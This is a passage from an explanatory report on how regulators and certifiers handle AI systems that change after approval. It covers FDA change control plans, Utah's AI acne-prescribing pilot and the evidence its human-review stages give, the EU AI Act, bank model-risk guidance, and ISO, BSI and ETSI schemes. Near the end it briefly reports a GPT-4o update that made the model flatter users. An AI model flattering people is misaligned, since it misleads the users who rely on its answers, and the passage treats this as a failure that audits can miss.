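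The plan depends on the manufacturer being able to test a change before it reaches patients. The manufacturer can't do that if the model's provider updates it without notice, and if the provider retires the old version, the manufacturer may be unable to keep using it. The FDA raises the first problem in its discussion paper, with a separate question about updates to another company's model, because the provider might trigger the change instead of the manufacturer. It has not yet answered that question.

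A manufacturer also has to decide what counts as a change. The FDA's list includes changes to the model, prompts, search method, safety filters, user interface, and the software that coordinates the steps. A plan that covers only new model versions would not cover a short instruction like the one that made Anthropic's programming assistant worse in April 2026.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further than the FDA's discussion paper by letting an AI system prescribe under an agreed schedule of human review. In a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription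 for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The schedule is sensible, but a clean record would prove less than it might seem to. If the physician finds no unsafe prescription among the first 100, the formula used for the airline's test gives

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the state could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. If the software gave 1 patient in 1,000 an unsafe prescription, there would be a 61% chance of finding none among the first 500.

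Even these limits depend on the physician noticing every unsafe prescription and on later patients resembling the first 500. If the early patients are mostly teenagers with mild acne, their results provide little evidence about the risk to a pregnant patient, who should avoid some of the treatments.

For a mild condition and a short list of creams, a limit of 0.6% may be good enough, because most mistakes would be reversible and the list excludes the most dangerous drugs. The same 500 cases would be poor evidence for letting software prescribe blood thinners. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. That AI has more drugs to get wrong, but it starts from an earlier prescription.

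The weekly sample is the weakest stage. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 200 is unsafe, the physician will see an unsafe one only about once every ten weeks. The stages Becker's describes depend on the number of patients, not the model version. If the company changes the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews will apply to the old version, so the state should require full review to start again after any important change.

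### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. These include software for selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act uses "provider" differently from the rest of this discussion. A company that builds a recruitment system on a rented model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that system. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties. Below, "the builder" means the company that builds and sells the recruitment system.

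The builder must show that its system achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The system must be transparent enough for customers to interpret its output and use it properly. Its data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For most of the listed uses, the builder carries out the conformity assessment itself, so under ISO's definitions the result is a declaration rather than a certification.

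The Act does not set a number for appropriate accuracy. A builder could report that its system ranks applicants correctly 92% of the time without showing whether the errors fall mainly on people with foreign qualifications, although the builder's duties on data and risk should lead it to check. Nor does the Act require a confidence score to match how often the system is right. People affected by some high-risk decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act doesn't set a test for whether that explanation is faithful. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

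Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to give builders up-to-date documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limits, including its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. This duty does not give builders a right to inspect the training data, and the Act does not oblige the model's provider to warn them before every change in the model's behaviour. A builder of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it requires, and that agreement is the best place to ask for notice of updates.

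After an update, the builder must decide whether the change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose the recruitment company's model provider releases a new snapshot. If the company's original assessment described such replacements and the tests each one must pass, the company has a good argument that a replacement that passes is not a substantial change. Planning for changes in this way resembles the FDA's change control plan. If the company didn't plan for the replacement and the new snapshot ranks older applicants lower, the change is probably substantial. But the company can't apply either criterion to an update it doesn't know about, and it may discover reduced compliance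 only by testing the system again.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has moved the deadline for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. It also means a company buying a high-risk system in December 2026 can't assume the builder has completed the assessment.

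### Finance has methods, but its main guidance excludes generative AI

Banks have long checked models that can lose them money. In guidance known as SR 11-7, issued in 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, asked banks to check whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also said that people who did not build the model should challenge it, and that these people need enough authority to be listened to.

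An airline could adopt the guidance's advice on models bought from other companies unchanged. A bank was expected to ask the vendor for test results and known limitations, and to plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. If the vendor kept the model's workings secret, the bank was expected to rely more on its own tests of the outputs.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition clearly covers a program that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting, and the bank can later check the estimates against actual defaults. A program that summarises loan applications fits the definition less well, and no later event shows whether a summary left out something important.

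In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so they can't treat the exclusion as permission to skip testing. But examiners have no agreed list of evidence to ask for, and each bank has to decide for itself how to handle all five problems.

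Securities regulators also need common methods. IOSCO, their international association, published an AI toolkit in 2026. Its guidance has no legal force unless a national regulator adopts it. IOSCO's 2025 report on AI in capital markets identified dependence on a few outside suppliers as one of the main risks. If many banks use the same model, one bad update could affect all of them on the same day, and testing each bank separately would not measure that shared risk.

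### What voluntary certificates cover

A company that needs evidence before the law catches up can turn to a voluntary scheme. The three below examine different things:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | BSI's language-model assessment | ETSI TS 104 008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme examines | How an organisation manages its AI | How one application performs in tests | Repeated measurements of a system in use |
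| What happens after a model update | The certificate normally remains valid | The results may no longer apply | New measurements may reveal a change |
| What a customer might wrongly conclude | The product is accurate | Later versions are equally good | Anything unmeasured is fine too |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. An auditor might check that someone has to approve each model update, that staff record incidents, and that managers act on the records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

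There is a good case for certifying management, because a test covers only one version and a company with sound procedures is more likely to test the next one too. The airline could also learn from the audit whether anyone at a supplier is responsible for telling customers about changes.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't measure how often the product is wrong. A company could follow its procedures carefully and still sell an assistant that gives dangerous answers to 1 question in 100. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and that August its server faults degraded some of Claude's answers. This didn't make the certificate false, because it doesn't guarantee that every answer will be good. Customers should also read a certificate's scope, which may cover only part of a company.

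BSI, a standards and certification body, introduced an assessment of language-model applications in October 2026. The assessor examines the model together with its prompt, search software and filters, so the results are much closer to what the airline wants to know. An independent tester also has less reason than the supplier to choose easy questions.

The result still depends on which questions the tester asks and how many, and it applies only to the version tested. If a supplier sells the same assistant to an airline and a hospital, a test with aviation questions provides almost no evidence about its medical answers. The airline should ask for the test report as well as the certificate, and check that the report states the model snapshot, the settings, the source of the questions and the number of failures.

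ETSI, a European standards body, takes a third approach in TS 104 008, which describes continuous auditing. An organisation using it first turns each requirement into something it can measure. Software then keeps collecting evidence from the system and compares it with the agreed limits, so the assessment doesn't depend on evidence from a single date. This suits hosted models better than a yearly audit. A yearly audit held in July would have missed all three of Anthropic's faults.

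Continuous auditing covers only what someone has chosen to measure. An audit built from OpenAI's existing tests would probably have passed the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. If a language model grades the answers, that model needs auditing too.

Frequent measurement can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an auditor checks 100 random answers every month and finds no dangerous ones for a year. The 1,200 clean results support a failure rate below about 0.25%, but only if the assistant stayed the same all year. If the provider replaced the model just before the last check, only 100 results come from the new version, and they support a failure rate below about 3%. A continuous certificate should therefore show when the system last changed and how much evidence the auditor has collected since then.
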